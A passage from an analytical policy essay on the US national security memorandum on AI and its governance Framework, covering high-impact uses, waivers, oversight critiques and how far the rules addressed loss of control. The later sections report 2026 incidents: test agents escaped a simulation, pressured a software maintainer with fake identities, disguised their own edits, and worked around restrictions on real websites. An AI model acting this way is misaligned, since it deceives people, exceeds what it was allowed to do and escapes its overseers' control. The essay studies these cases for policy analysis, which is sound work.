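- classifying someone as a terrorist or an insider threat;
- determining someone's immigration status;
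- working with chemical, biological or nuclear materials that someone might turn into weapons by accident;
- deploying certain malicious software that rewrites itself;
- producing finished intelligence analysis with AI alone.

The high-impact category also included uses that the civilian rules, OMB's M-24-10, treated as risky, such as face recognition and social media monitoring, but only if they took place in the United States, affected Americans or concerned immigration. A program that monitored social media in Texas was therefore high-impact by default, but the same program might not be if it operated in Jordan.

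A use affected federal personnel if the AI's output was "a significant basis" for a decision with a serious effect on a service member, a civilian employee or someone with a job offer. Typical examples were decisions about pay, promotion, dismissal and medical diagnoses. Agencies had to apply all the high-impact safeguards to these uses, and some extra ones. It was unclear whether the category covered job applicants without an offer. The Framework listed "making hiring decisions" among the examples, but a program that screens résumés rejects people before they have an offer.

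Department heads had to add further categories as needed and publish the unclassified ones.

### The required safeguards

An agency had to start with a risk and impact assessment, which was supposed to show that AI suited the task better than the alternatives. If the benefits did not "meaningfully outweigh" the remaining risks, the agency was not supposed to use the system.

Agencies also had to review the data behind a system. Developers of commercial models rarely hand over their training data, and when they didn't, the agency had to get a description from the supplier. It then had to record where the data came from, whether they covered the situations the system would meet, and how it would measure errors. Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center, writing in Just Security's *The U.S. National Security Memorandum on AI*, called the data review a welcome addition to OMB's approach.

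The main safeguards differed in how firmly the drafters worded them:

| Safeguard | What the agency had to do | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| Risk and impact assessment | Identify the purpose, benefits and risks | Firm, but most details are under "should" |
| Data review | Judge whether the data are good enough and suit the task | "To the extent practicable" |
| Realistic testing | Confirm that the system works as intended in a realistic setting | Firm |
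| Independent evaluation | Have someone outside the development team evaluate the system | "To the extent practicable" |
| Bias check | Find and reduce causes of unlawful discrimination | Firm, but compares groups only "if applicable" |
| Operator training | Teach operators the system's limits and likely failures, and assess them | Firm |
| Human oversight | Make clear which people are accountable for decisions | "Appropriate" oversight |
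| Monitoring | Keep testing the system's performance and risks | Firm, but sets no interval |
| Inventory | List high-impact uses every year for the national security adviser | Firm |

Under the softer wording, an agency that found an independent evaluation impracticable could skip it without a waiver and still comply. The missing evaluation would therefore not appear in any count of waivers.

By 23 December 2024 each covered agency also needed a Chief AI Officer and an AI Governance Board of senior officials responsible for areas such as law, privacy, cybersecurity and budgets. Other officials, reporting directly to the head of the agency or the principal deputy, had to oversee privacy, civil liberties and safety. Their suggested duties included investigating misuse and making sure people could complain anonymously. Agencies also had to clarify their whistleblower protections so that staff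 could report harmful AI.

### An example: flagging insider threats

Suppose an intelligence agency with 20,000 employees wants a model that flags possible insider threats, meaning staff who might leak secrets or spy for another country. The model would use badge records, printing and searches on the agency's classified network to give each employee a weekly score. Investigators would look into the employees with the highest scores.

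The model is high-impact by default, because the list includes classifying people as insider threats when the result could affect their jobs or freedom. It also counts as AI affecting federal personnel if a score can contribute to someone losing a security clearance. The agency might reply that a score only opens an inquiry and that any dismissal rests on what the investigators find, but that reply is weak if the scores largely determine whom they investigate. The agency would have a stronger argument about contractors, who often work beside government staff but may not count as part of the "Federal civilian workforce". Contractors would still benefit from the high-impact safeguards.

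A ban could also apply to the design. If the supplier offered a feature that measured anger in employees' emails, the agency would need a "lawful and justified reason" to use it. The Framework's only example of such a reason is supporting the health of staff who have consented. Catching spies is quite different, but the agency's lawyers could still argue that it is lawful and justified.

The project team must first write the assessment and review the data. The agency may have caught only a handful of spies in its history, too few to show what spying looks like in badge records, so the team might ask volunteers to imitate a leaker and test whether the model flags them.

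The realistic test matters most here. Suppose that ten of the 20,000 employees are threats, and that the model catches nine of them but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It will flag about 200 innocent people, so only about one flag in 23 will be correct. The model could still be useful, since investigators would have about 209 people to check instead of 20,000. But they would have to treat a flag as a reason to investigate, not as evidence of guilt. The Framework required agencies to guard against "automation bias", the habit of trusting a machine too readily.

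The team must also check whether the model flags some groups unfairly. For example, employees with family abroad may travel more and keep odder hours, so the model might flag them more often without being any better at finding spies among them.

The Framework required each agency to decide in its own policies who would approve an ordinary high-impact system, with senior leaders approving the riskiest uses. Someone outside the development team would evaluate the model if practicable, and the Governance Board would have access to the result.

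The agency had to consult the workforce, notify employees and obtain their consent, but only "as appropriate". An agency is unlikely to ask a suspected spy for consent, and a general notice that it monitors the network might be enough. If a score contributed to the loss of a clearance, the agency had to tell the employee that AI had informed the decision, as far as law and policy allowed. Where practicable, it also had to let the employee dispute the decision before a human. It did not have to explain the score, or tell the 200 innocent employees anything if the investigators cleared them without taking action.

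**How a waiver works.** Now suppose that newspapers print some of the agency's secrets while the model is still in testing, and the director wants it running by Monday. Skipping the realistic test requires a waiver:

1. The Chief AI Officer consults the civil liberties and privacy officers "or other relevant agency officials". Read literally, the "or" lets the Chief AI Officer leave the privacy staff out.
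2. The Chief AI Officer decides in writing, after assessing the risks of this particular system, that the test would do more harm than good. The permitted grounds are increased risk to privacy, civil liberties or safety, "exceptionally grave damage to national security", or "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". No deputy may make the decision.
3. The Chief AI Officer tells the agency's leaders immediately, and the department head and the national security adviser within three days.
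4. The waiver lasts for one year at most. The Chief AI Officer must review it every year, and sooner if circumstances change significantly, but can renew it any number of times.

The waiver would cover only this model and this safeguard. A Chief AI Officer could not waive a ban. It is less clear whether the officer could waive the notice to employees. Waivers applied to "minimum-risk management practices", and the Framework listed the employee protections separately as "additional procedural safeguards".

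### Bans with conditions attached

The phrase "intent or purpose" weakened some of the bans much more than others. An agency that used an emotion detector could hardly deny its purpose, but a model can discriminate without anyone intending it to. If a model for screening airline passengers unintentionally picked out Muslims more often than other travelers, the ban would not apply. The agency would have to rely on the bias check, which its Chief AI Officer could waive.

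Seven of the nine bans also had a further condition. Two covered only "unlawful" conduct, which was already illegal. Repeating a legal duty adds no new limit, though it does give a compliance officer grounds to stop a project long before a judge sees it. The bans on casualty estimates and unlabeled intelligence reports were in effect instructions on how to produce such estimates and reports properly.

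Patrick Toomey of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) objected to the bans' narrow wording, such as the word "solely" in the ban on tracking people for exercising their rights. He said the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security had a long record of evading such limits by naming another reason, "however vague or unfounded". Patel made the same point. In the insider-threat example, an agency could not target employees just for attending a protest, but it could feed protest attendance into the model alongside 40 other signals.

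The drafters had a reason to include a word like "solely". An analyst who follows a terrorist recruiter needs to consider the recruiter's speeches, even if the speeches are legal. But the drafters could have required independent evidence of a threat, which would have been a much stricter requirement.

Suresh Venkatasubramanian was more generous. He had not assumed that the national security agencies would accept any bans, and he was glad to see emotion detection on the list of banned uses despite the exception. Asked whether the memorandum placed meaningful limits on the agencies, he said "kind of, maybe".

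### Agencies judging themselves

In March 2024 the ACLU had complained that exceptions for national security and law enforcement undercut OMB's civilian rules. The Framework closed part of that gap, and Toomey praised some of its measures, including the requirement to assess systems for risk and bias. But the ACLU still thought the Framework left agencies to "police themselves" (ABC News, *New rules for US national security agencies balance AI's promise*). The Center for Democracy and Technology, another advocacy group, had similar doubts (Miller, 2024, *Biden administration's government guardrails for AI face criticism from advocacy groups*).

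The Chief AI Officer's role supports the complaint. The same person had to remove barriers to AI use, oversee compliance, grant waivers, and chair the Governance Board or choose its chair. An official who had persuaded an agency to buy a system could therefore also decide whether it could skip a test. The Framework also suggested the Chief AI Officer as a possible independent evaluator.

This arrangement had some advantages. Waiver decisions need someone who understands the technology, and the ban on delegation made a senior official responsible for each one. The three-day rule also meant that the national security adviser would hear of each waiver soon after it was granted. The Framework did not give the adviser a veto, but few Chief AI Officers would ignore an objection from the White House.

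The main weakness was the "unacceptable impediment" ground. The Framework did not define it, and almost any safeguard impedes an agency in a hurry. The other grounds required some risk or damage, but under this one a missed deadline could be enough if the officer thought the operation was critical.

Ashley Deeks had argued that officials from several agencies should jointly review high-impact operations, as they reportedly do for targeted killings and offensive cyber operations. She also wanted a high bar for any waiver of that review. The Framework did not adopt the idea. A committee could not have examined every program that ranks candidates for promotion, but it could probably have examined the waivers, which were supposed to be exceptional.

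Brianna Rosen wanted a mandatory outside board. She told Just Security that it was a problem if the intelligence agencies were "grading [their] own homework", and that whistleblower protection was no substitute for oversight. Patel doubted that internal offices could provide that oversight. She said two such offices at the Department of Homeland Security had repeatedly failed to stop abuses such as racial profiling and the compiling of intelligence reports on journalists, because they had weak powers and little support from the department's leaders. She and Toomey pointed to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal body that reviews counterterrorism programs. Neither the memorandum nor the Framework mentioned it.

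The critics slightly overstated how isolated the agencies were from outside scrutiny. The Framework required civil liberties officers to include every waiver in the regular reports that a 2007 law has them send to committees of Congress and the oversight board. Those bodies were therefore due to see the waivers, though only after agencies had granted them.

Biden's officials mostly defended the rules on other grounds. On the White House press call, a reporter cited a new paper from the AI Now Institute, a research group, about the high error rates of commercial AI and its use of Americans' personal data. An official answered that agencies had to accredit their systems, that they were starting with pilots, and that a group of government lawyers was working on new legal questions. The official also said the Framework would "be continuously updated", and Sullivan promised regular updates too.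 This was a reasonable answer to the worry that the rules would be careless or out of date, but it did not answer the ACLU, because everyone the official mentioned worked for the executive branch.

The official described Biden's efforts to stop foreign adversaries from buying Americans' personal data through data brokers. The reporter had also raised the possibility that American agencies might adopt AI tools trained on such data, but the official did not address it.

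### People outside the government

Toomey complained that the memorandum did not mention notice or redress for individuals. The Framework provided some of both for federal employees, but less protection for everyone else. If the agency in the example adapted its model to put travelers on a watchlist, the new version would also be high-impact, but the agency would not have to tell a traveler that AI had contributed to the decision.

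The need for secrecy explains some of the difference, since a notice could warn a real terrorist. Toomey accepted that the timing and content of a notice might depend on the circumstances, but not that people should get none. That seems right to me, because an agency could notify someone after closing a case, or let a court-approved lawyer see the evidence. The Framework did suggest that oversight officials set up procedures for complaints and redress, but people can't complain about a system they don't know exists.

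A footnote exempted several activities from the Framework altogether, including:

- research that was not meant to produce a particular application for the agency;
- trying out a commercial product only to decide whether to buy it;
- carrying out the required tests under controlled conditions.

Most of these exemptions were necessary, because an agency can't finish testing a system before it has permission to test it. But a trial can turn into ordinary use. If the agency in the example ran its model on real employees for six months and investigated those the model flagged, calling it a pilot would not protect them. The Framework encouraged closely monitored pilots for the last stage of testing, but it did not define "controlled testing conditions" or limit how long a test could last.

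### What the public could expect to see

The memorandum directed departments to publish their guidance as far as feasible. Under the Framework, the public would also see any categories that department heads added to the lists, a yearly count of waivers, and as much of the yearly oversight reports as secrecy allowed. The inventory of high-impact uses went only to the national security adviser.

If the Pentagon reported only that it had seven active waivers, nobody outside could tell whether they concerned a program for scheduling medical checkups or one for estimating civilian deaths. The oversight reports could have explained this, but Patel noted that similar reports had often been sanitized and contained little detail. She expected that a broad reading of the duty to protect "sources and methods" (how the agencies get their information) might leave even less.

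Civilian agencies have to disclose more, even under Trump. The *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) requires them, with limited exceptions, to inventory their AI uses every year and to provide information about their waivers. Spy agencies have better reasons for secrecy, because a list of what the NSA does with AI would help its surveillance targets. But the Framework could have required them to disclose a total for each category of high-impact use, which would reveal much less.

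Deeks called the result a "double black box" because even an AI system's developers often can't explain how it reached an answer, and the agency using it works in secret.

### What agencies did

The memorandum required eight departments and offices to issue guidance by 22 April 2025. The best public evidence concerns three of them, and nearly all of it dates from before Trump took office.

The intelligence agencies left the clearest record. On 17 January 2025, three days before the inauguration, Director of National Intelligence Avril Haines signed a directive that applied to all of them, *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence* (Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), 2025). It ordered their overall Chief AI Officer to write a common risk framework that would include, at a minimum, the bans and safeguards of Biden's Framework. Each agency had to keep an inventory of its restricted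 uses and report waivers within three days to the overall Chief AI Officer, who had to make them available to ODNI's civil liberties officer.

Haines's directive also went beyond the Framework by requiring agencies to audit their AI systems periodically and enter every model in a central register. Agencies had to tell recipients when AI had largely produced a piece of intelligence, unless secrecy prevented it. They also had to ensure that staff could challenge and reject an AI system's recommendations when appropriate. In the insider-threat example, an investigator who thought a flag was wrong could have relied on that rule to overrule the model. But the agencies would audit themselves, so the directive did not address the critics' main objection.

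Trump's officials later amended the directive to reflect his orders against diversity programs, but they left its references to the memorandum and the Framework in place. This shows that the rules still formally bound the intelligence agencies after the change of president.

It is unclear whether the agencies followed the rules. Defense One's *ODNI is building a framework to boost spy agencies' AI adoption* (March 2026) reported that ODNI was still developing a policy framework and standards for AI, to speed up its use in cybersecurity and other tools. This may have been separate from the risk framework that Haines ordered, but if it was the same project, it was almost a year behind the April 2025 date.

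The Department of Homeland Security issued its own directive in January 2025, which banned some uses of AI and added new duties for managing it, according to FedScoop's *New DHS AI directive sets prohibited uses, expands acquisition governance*. CDO Magazine reported that the directive covered the department's intelligence offices and national security systems as well as its civilian work. Having one directive for the whole department partly addressed Patel's complaint that nobody could tell which rules applied to which program.

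The Pentagon had also started before the deadline. A week after the signing, an official described to DefenseScoop (2024) an online toolkit that translates the department's ethical principles for AI into technical steps for each stage of a project. In late 2024 the Pentagon's AI office, CDAO, said in its *Statement on DoD's Compliance with M-24-10 and Transparency of AI Use* (2024) that it was writing department-wide guidance on how to apply, and certify compliance with, the safeguards in both M-24-10 and the memorandum. It also reported that the department had no waivers and did not plan to issue any for the time being. This referred only to the civilian rules, because the Framework's safeguards were not yet due and the Pentagon had no need to waive them.

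On 3 April 2025, 19 days before the deadline, OMB replaced M-24-10 with new civilian rules, M-25-21. The new rules kept the Chief AI Officers and the yearly inventories. But the Framework's list of high-impact uses referred to an appendix of M-24-10, so agencies had to look up part of the list in a document no longer in force. There is no public sign that Trump's NSC updated the Framework to fix this.

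The public record after 22 April is almost empty. Searches have found no finished Pentagon guidance under the Framework and no waiver count from the Pentagon or the Director of National Intelligence. The first yearly counts should have appeared by April 2026 at the latest, about six weeks before Trump rescinded the Framework. Some waivers may be listed in the agencies' civil liberties reports, and officials may have sent inventories to the national security adviser in secret, as the rules intended. The missing documents therefore don't prove that agencies ignored the safeguards, but without them nobody outside the government can say how many high-impact systems the agencies had, how many they tested, or whether they ever rejected one.

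The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, criticized the repeal for removing concrete steps to protect people's rights. Part of the structure rests on a separate federal law, reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Title 50, §3334m*, which requires each intelligence agency to have a Chief AI Officer and the overall Chief AI Officer to set testing standards according to risk. Those officials kept their jobs when the Framework lapsed.

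## How far the memorandum addressed loss of control

Most of the Framework's safeguards are designed for software that gives an answer and leaves people to act on it. Loss of control, in which a system acts against its operators' intentions and they can't readily stop it, is a different kind of failure. Neither the memorandum nor the Framework uses the term, but both contain relevant provisions.

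### The relevant provisions

The last item below comes from the *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security*, and the others come from the White House text of the memorandum.

| Provision | What it mentions | What it required |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3(c) | "System autonomy" | AISI had to build a lasting ability to assess this risk in voluntary tests |
| 3.3(e)(i) | Models that "autonomously carry out malicious behavior" | AISI had to pursue tests of at least two unreleased models for this ability |
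| 3.3(e)(i) | Models that automate the making of other dangerous models | The same tests had to cover this ability |
| 3.3(h)(i) | Interpretability | Eight agencies had to prioritize safety research, which "may include" this subject |
| Section 7 | "Unintended behavior of AI models" | Nothing by itself, since it is part of the definition of AI safety |
| Section 7 | Evasion of human control, through a definition borrowed from Executive Order 14110 | Nothing by itself |
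| Framework, high-impact list | Malicious software that lets AI rewrite code or spread on its own | Agencies had to apply the usual safeguards |

The memorandum does not define "system autonomy". The term could mean how much a model can do without help, or how often it does things that nobody asked for. Subsection 3.3(e)(i) points to the first meaning, because it directed AISI to assess models' "capabilities". Such a test shows what a model can do when testers ask, but loss of control also depends on what the model does without being asked.

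Tests of ability are still useful, because a model that can't break into a computer or copy itself to another is unlikely to escape anyone's control for long, however badly it behaves. That was a fair reason not to worry much about the models of 2024, but it gets weaker as models improve.

Souly, Kirk and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute have since tested behavior more directly. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, they examined whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI laboratory. They found no confirmed sabotage, though two Claude models often refused to help with some of the work. The memorandum did not order a test of this kind, but the US AI Safety Institute could have run one because it was free to add other risks to its list.

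The item on models that make other models matters because if an AI system does most of the work on its successor, its makers see less of that work, and the successor may inherit a flaw that nobody noticed. The drafters were early to address this. In late 2025 Ben Buchanan, Biden's former AI adviser, was still describing Google's AlphaEvolve system as the best evidence so far of AI helping to improve AI, in ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*. AlphaEvolve had found a faster way to multiply matrices, a core operation in training. But the memorandum covers only the making of models "with such capabilities", meaning the weapons, hacking and malicious abilities listed just before, so a model that merely sped up ordinary AI research would fall outside it.

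The memorandum listed interpretability, the study of how a model's internal workings produce its answers, as one possible research topic alongside privacy technology, the labeling of fake videos and several others. Interpretability could help with a system that behaves well only while people are watching, because researchers would not have to rely on its behavior alone. But the memorandum set no budget or deadline, and an agency could have complied by working only on detecting fakes. The list does not mention alignment, the problem of making a model pursue the goals its developers intended.

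The Framework's entry on malicious software, which concerns the government's own cyber weapons, comes closer to loss of control than anything else in the document. If the NSA released a program into an enemy's network, and AI inside the program rewrote its code to get past each new defense, the program might spread to a hospital in a neutral country. Its makers might no longer know exactly what it did or how to recall it. The Framework classed such software as high-impact rather than banning it, so an agency could use it after the required assessment and tests, which the agency's Chief AI Officer could waive. The entry would not cover an AI agent that maintained the NSA's own servers, because such an agent isn't malicious software.

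The Framework also directed the military to follow the 2023 political declaration on military AI, which calls for safeguards such as the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that shows unintended behavior. This was the closest the Framework came to requiring an off switch, and it applied only to military uses.

### The definition borrowed from the 2023 order

The memorandum's clearest reference to loss of control is in one of the definitions that Section 7 adopted from Executive Order 14110, that of a "dual-use foundation model". The order gives three examples of the dangerous tasks at which such a model performs well, or could easily be made to: helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation".

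The order doesn't specify who evades human control. It could be a fraudster who uses a model to hide from auditors, or a model that deceives its operators. The other two examples describe people using a model, which supports the first reading. But "human control" would be an odd term for what a fraudster escapes, so the example was probably meant to include evasion by the model itself.

A model still meets the definition if its developer has added safeguards against the dangerous uses. In an explanation of this clause of Biden's order, Paul Scharre of the think tank CNAS (2023) pointed out that anyone with a copy of a trained model can often modify it for a few hundred dollars and easily train the safeguards away.

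The memorandum made little use of the borrowed definition. Its orders to test models before release used a different term, "frontier AI model", defined by general performance rather than danger. "Dual-use foundation model" appears mainly in the orders on guidance and warnings. AISI had to write guidance on managing the risks of such models, but the five topics the memorandum listed did not include autonomy or deception. AISI also had to contact the developer if an agency found that such a model "could be used to harm public safety significantly". Even if a model met the definition because it evaded human control, the warning still depended on how someone might use it.

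The memorandum kept little else from the 2023 order that related to control. The order defined red-teaming as a search for flaws that include "unforeseen or undesirable system behaviors". The memorandum mentioned red-teaming only once, for the Energy Department's nuclear tests. Until NIST had written guidance on testing, the order also required developers of the largest models to report any tests they had run on "the possibility for self-replication or propagation". The memorandum had no similar reporting provision for companies.

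Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025 through Executive Order 14148, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes. That ended the reporting requirement. The memorandum stayed in force for another 16 months, but its only mention of evading human control was by reference to a definition in the rescinded order. Agencies could reasonably have kept using that definition, since Biden had adopted it separately in the memorandum, but the rescission gave them another reason to overlook it.

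### Gaps in the text

Section 4.2(c) listed nine risks that the heads of agencies had to watch for in their own use of AI:

- physical harm;
- loss of privacy;
- discrimination;
- operators who don't understand a system;
- lack of transparency;
- lack of accountability;
- leaks of the data used in training;
- poor performance;
- deliberate manipulation by enemies.

Most of these risks involve a person misusing, misunderstanding or attacking the software, or the software doing its job badly. None involves a system pursuing aims of its own. An AI agent that hid a failed task from its supervisors would pose a different problem, because it might be very good at something it shouldn't be doing.

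Physical harm is the broadest item on the list, covering "unintended risks to human life or property" whatever their cause. Under the Framework, agencies also had to identify further risks specific to each use. An official worried about losing control of a system therefore had authority to act. But officials with many systems to assess tend to work from the list they have, and nothing on this one would have prompted them to consider loss of control. The list does not include "controllability" or "steerability", two terms in Trump's 2026 replacement.

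The memorandum also did not bar companies from releasing models that failed tests. The Framework did set such a rule for agencies' own high-impact uses. An agency had to test a system in a realistic context to confirm that it would perform as intended, "or else the agency should not use the AI system". An AI agent that ignored its operators during the test would have failed. This requirement was probably the most useful protection against loss of control in either document.

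The testing requirement had large gaps, though. A Chief AI Officer could waive it, and it applied only to high-impact uses and those affecting federal staff. A program that routinely patches an agency's servers might fall into neither category, even though its access would make a failure hard to contain. A system that behaves differently when it detects a test could also pass. The Framework required agencies to keep monitoring high-impact systems and to let staff report "unsafe, anomalous" uses, but it did not require a plan for shutting a system down or revoking its access.

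AISI had to test models for autonomy but had no say in which models agencies used. Suppose its staff found that a new model tended to switch off logging software whenever the logs slowed it down. They would tell the developer and the national security adviser, and other agencies "as appropriate". An intelligence agency planning to let the model run its servers might not hear about the finding, and would decide for itself whether to go ahead even if it did.

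The reason for leaving such decisions to the agencies is that only they know their secret work. That applies well to accuracy, which varies from task to task, but a model that tends to disable logs could do so for any user. A central tester's findings would therefore be more useful on log-disabling than on accuracy, but the memorandum gave them no more weight.

### Why the drafters put misuse first

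In an August 2025 interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Jake Sullivan on Navigating AI Uncertainty and Managing Competition with China*, Jake Sullivan sorted the questions about AI into security, economics, society and a fourth group he called existential, which included machines whose goals don't match their makers'. He stressed that he took this last group seriously but found it "too imponderable at the moment", and he felt less able to answer it than to deal with problems such as cyberattacks. He said that working on the nearer problems would "build muscles" for the larger ones.

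The interviewer, Nathan Labenz, replied that this depends on how much time there is. Sullivan had said earlier in the interview that transformative AI might arrive within a couple of years, and that as national security adviser he had felt he needed to plan for that possibility. His view strengthens Labenz's reply, because a government that may have only two years can't count on having time to practice with easier problems first.

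His categories also group very different problems together. A machine takeover is hard to plan for, but an agent that ignores a restriction on a government network is an ordinary security problem with an unusual cause. It needs ordinary measures such as limited access, good logs and someone who can shut the agent down. The memorandum could have addressed this smaller problem without settling anything about a takeover.

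Buchanan defended the administration's caution in a March 2025 interview with Ezra Klein of the New York Times, *The Government Knows AGI is Coming* (2025). AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means a system that can outperform people at almost any cognitive task. Klein was frustrated that officials described AI as perhaps the most transformative technology in history but left nearly everything voluntary. Buchanan answered that a government needs to understand what it is doing before it acts. He saw no contradiction in expecting powerful AI soon "without having the 14-point plan". He said the Biden team had been "building a foundation", including AISI, for whoever was in office when the technology arrived.

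Evidence from 2024 gives this defense some support. A binding rule on autonomous systems written that year might well have addressed the wrong problem. The two models that AISI tested that autumn were not far ahead of those already on sale, and in 2026 the UK AI Security Institute wrote that deception by an AI system in pursuit of a goal had been "largely theoretical" until recently. The memorandum also left room to adjust. The US AISI could add risks to its tests and had to tell the president every year whether its methods were good enough, and a committee of deputies could revise the Framework without a new memorandum.

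The argument against detailed rules doesn't explain why the drafters left loss of control off the memorandum's list of risks and out of its topics for guidance. Including it would have taken little effort and required no forecast. The drafters must have known about the subject, because Biden's 2023 executive order had mentioned deception and self-replication. AISI's draft guidance then dealt only with misuse, as the memorandum's list of topics had encouraged.

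Colin Shea-Blymyer, a research fellow at CSET, a Georgetown University research center, counted eight tasks that the memorandum gave wholly or partly to AISI with deadlines in the coming year. He noted that the institute lacked significant funding and staff. An office in that position will put off work that its orders allow but do not require. When Trump's commerce secretary renamed the institute in 2025, his list of example risks did not include autonomy. Buchanan's plan had left such choices to the next administration.

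Sullivan and Buchanan both spoke mainly about adoption when they recalled the memorandum. Sullivan summed it up as a call to move faster and more urgently. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that it had given the intelligence agencies "top cover", meaning the president's backing, to change how they worked. He said he was "deathly afraid" that America would invent AI and another country would learn to fight with it, as Germany did with the tank after Britain and France had invented it. Buchanan disclosed in the same interview that he advises Anthropic, which gives him an interest in government use of AI, though his views predate that work. A drafter with this fear would naturally think of AI as equipment, and of safety as who holds it and how well it works.

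### The response from safety groups

Organizations that worry about losing control of AI mostly welcomed the memorandum. In the Future of Life Institute's *FLI Statement on White House National Security Memorandum* (2024), published four days after the signing, policy specialist Hamza Chaudhry called it "a critical step" toward dealing with the risks of unchecked AI development and praised the new powers for AISI. He also warned against a purely competitive approach, asked for cooperation with rivals as well as allies, and wanted the government to replace voluntary commitments with requirements.

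Chaudhry did not mention loss of control. Compulsory testing by AISI would have closed one gap, because a reckless company could no longer have refused. But the results would still have been mainly about what models could do, and agencies would still have been free to use a model that had done badly.

The Center for AI Safety's *White House Issues First National Security Memo on AI* summarized the testing orders and the Framework's bans without criticism. The same issue of the center's newsletter reported that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, was using his new Nobel Prize to warn about the difficulty of controlling advanced AI, but it did not connect the two stories. None of the CSET experts who commented on the memorandum mentioned loss of control.

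This silence could mean that specialists found the balance about right for 2024. But the reactions were brief and written within days of the long document's release. Safety groups also had a strong reason to be pleased, because the president had just given formal duties to an institute that many of them wanted to survive the election. They may have thought it unwise to start by pointing out what was missing.

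Harsher criticism came from readers of LessWrong, an online forum where many people discuss the dangers of AI. After the Klein interview, they criticized the Biden team's general attitude more than the memorandum. One commenter on *The Government Knows AGI is Coming* was very skeptical that AI companies were about to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. But he thought that even a 10% chance of it by 2028 justified drastic action, such as nationalizing the companies or banning the work. He believed that officials who accepted the companies' forecasts and responded so mildly had not understood those forecasts.

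The commenter was right that a government doesn't have to be sure of a danger before acting on it. Buchanan would presumably reply that a drastic step can also do great harm if officials don't know what they are trying to prevent. Neither argument is a reason to avoid the modest measures that the drafters could have taken, such as telling agencies to plan for an AI system that won't follow instructions.

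The Future of Life Institute took a more specific position in September 2026, when its policy director, Mark Brakel, called for pressure on AI companies to immediately limit recursive self-improvement (the use of AI to build better AI). The memorandum had addressed this only through a test.

### The British test of July 2026

Two sets of events in 2026 can be compared with what the memorandum would have required. Both came to light after Trump rescinded it on 5 June, so none of it was in force by then.

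On 28 July security staff at the UK AI Security Institute noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. According to the institute's *Incident Report*, it had been giving AI agents a hacking challenge on simulated networks, with 122 attempts across seven models. In 10 attempts the agents went beyond the simulation and took 19 actions aimed at real people and organizations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

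In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It looked up the people who ran the project and created fake identities to pressure one of them to accept the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. A human maintainer rejected the code, and the institute found no resulting harm.

The test conditions were unusual. The testers had allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In some attempts, a faulty prompt made the challenge appear impossible to solve within the rules. But agents also misbehaved when the instructions were sound, and nobody had told them to deceive anyone.

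When the institute published the report, it could not say when the agent had understood that its actions were real, or how far the agent had believed it was in a fictional test. The evidence on that point was mixed. The institute also could not say how likely such behavior would be under other conditions.

This was only partly a loss of control. The agent acted against its operators' intentions, but it did not try to break out of its isolated computer, and staff easily ended every run within an hour of the alert. But the actions had begun on 25 July, and the institute had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran.

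The memorandum did provide for the discovery of behavior like the agent's, which its phrase "autonomously carry out malicious behavior" describes almost perfectly. If AISI had run the same test under the memorandum, it could have reported the result to the developers and the national security adviser. If the British had shared their findings with AISI, those findings would have belonged in AISI's yearly report to the president. The order to warn a developer about a model that "could be used" to cause serious harm would probably also have applied, if only because a person could direct the same skills at a target.

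The memorandum included almost no provisions for a test that goes wrong. Neither document included instructions for testers to restrict internet access, watch an agent in real time or notify strangers it had approached. The memorandum did call for safeguards in future classified tests on chemical and biological weapons, but these were meant to protect secrets and keep other countries from misreading the tests.

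The Framework would not have filled the gap. It covered AI only as part of a national security system, and it exempted work on government-wide methods for testing AI. The British staff were comparing an old simulated network with a new one, which an American agency could have described as work of that kind. A separate exemption for required tests applied only under "controlled testing conditions", and a test with open internet access might not have qualified. Even if the Framework had applied, its entry on malicious software covered programs "designed" to let AI write code or spread without oversight, but the agent, not a person, designed this attack.

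### Unintended actions on real websites

The second set of events involved Anthropic's own work. In October 2026 the company reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases Claude had met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Anthropic described the impact as minimal and suspended live internet access in its internal evaluations.

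The memorandum would have required nothing of Anthropic, since it gave no orders to companies. The reporting rule in Biden's 2023 order might have covered some of this, but it required companies to report the results of safety tests, and an employee's everyday use of a model is not a test. The agencies whose websites Claude had visited would have had no duty under section 4.2(c) either, because it covered risks "directly tied to their agency's development and use of AI", and in this case they were neither developing nor using the AI. The Pentagon, the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA were supposed to publish advice on known AI security threats where appropriate, which could have helped website owners afterwards.

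Better tests of ability would not necessarily have predicted such behavior. In a separate assessment of incidents during cybersecurity testing, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 did unusually badly on measures of recklessness and willingness to probe boundaries. The company searched its training process for the cause of the model's biased reasoning but could not identify a single cause. It also described how hard it is to build tests that predict a model's behavior in the real world. A government office with a few weeks and a voluntary agreement would find this at least as hard as a developer with full access to its own model.

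Section 4.1(k), which covers warnings between the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies and does not involve AISI, fits both sets of events best. It applied when a system "developed, deployed, or used by a contractor" showed safety risks, even if no one had misused the system and the failure had happened outside a government network. Anthropic and OpenAI both won Pentagon contracts in 2025. Once warned, an agency that relied on the same model for a high-impact use would have had to reduce the new risk "as appropriate", but it could have decided that no change was appropriate and kept the model running.

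## The memorandum under the Trump administration, January 2025 to June 2026

NSM-25 was in force for 589 days, and Trump was president for 501 of them. On his first day he revoked the executive order that had called for it, but he left the memorandum in place until 5 June 2026. Meanwhile, his officials wrote their own policies on many of the same subjects.

### In force and under review

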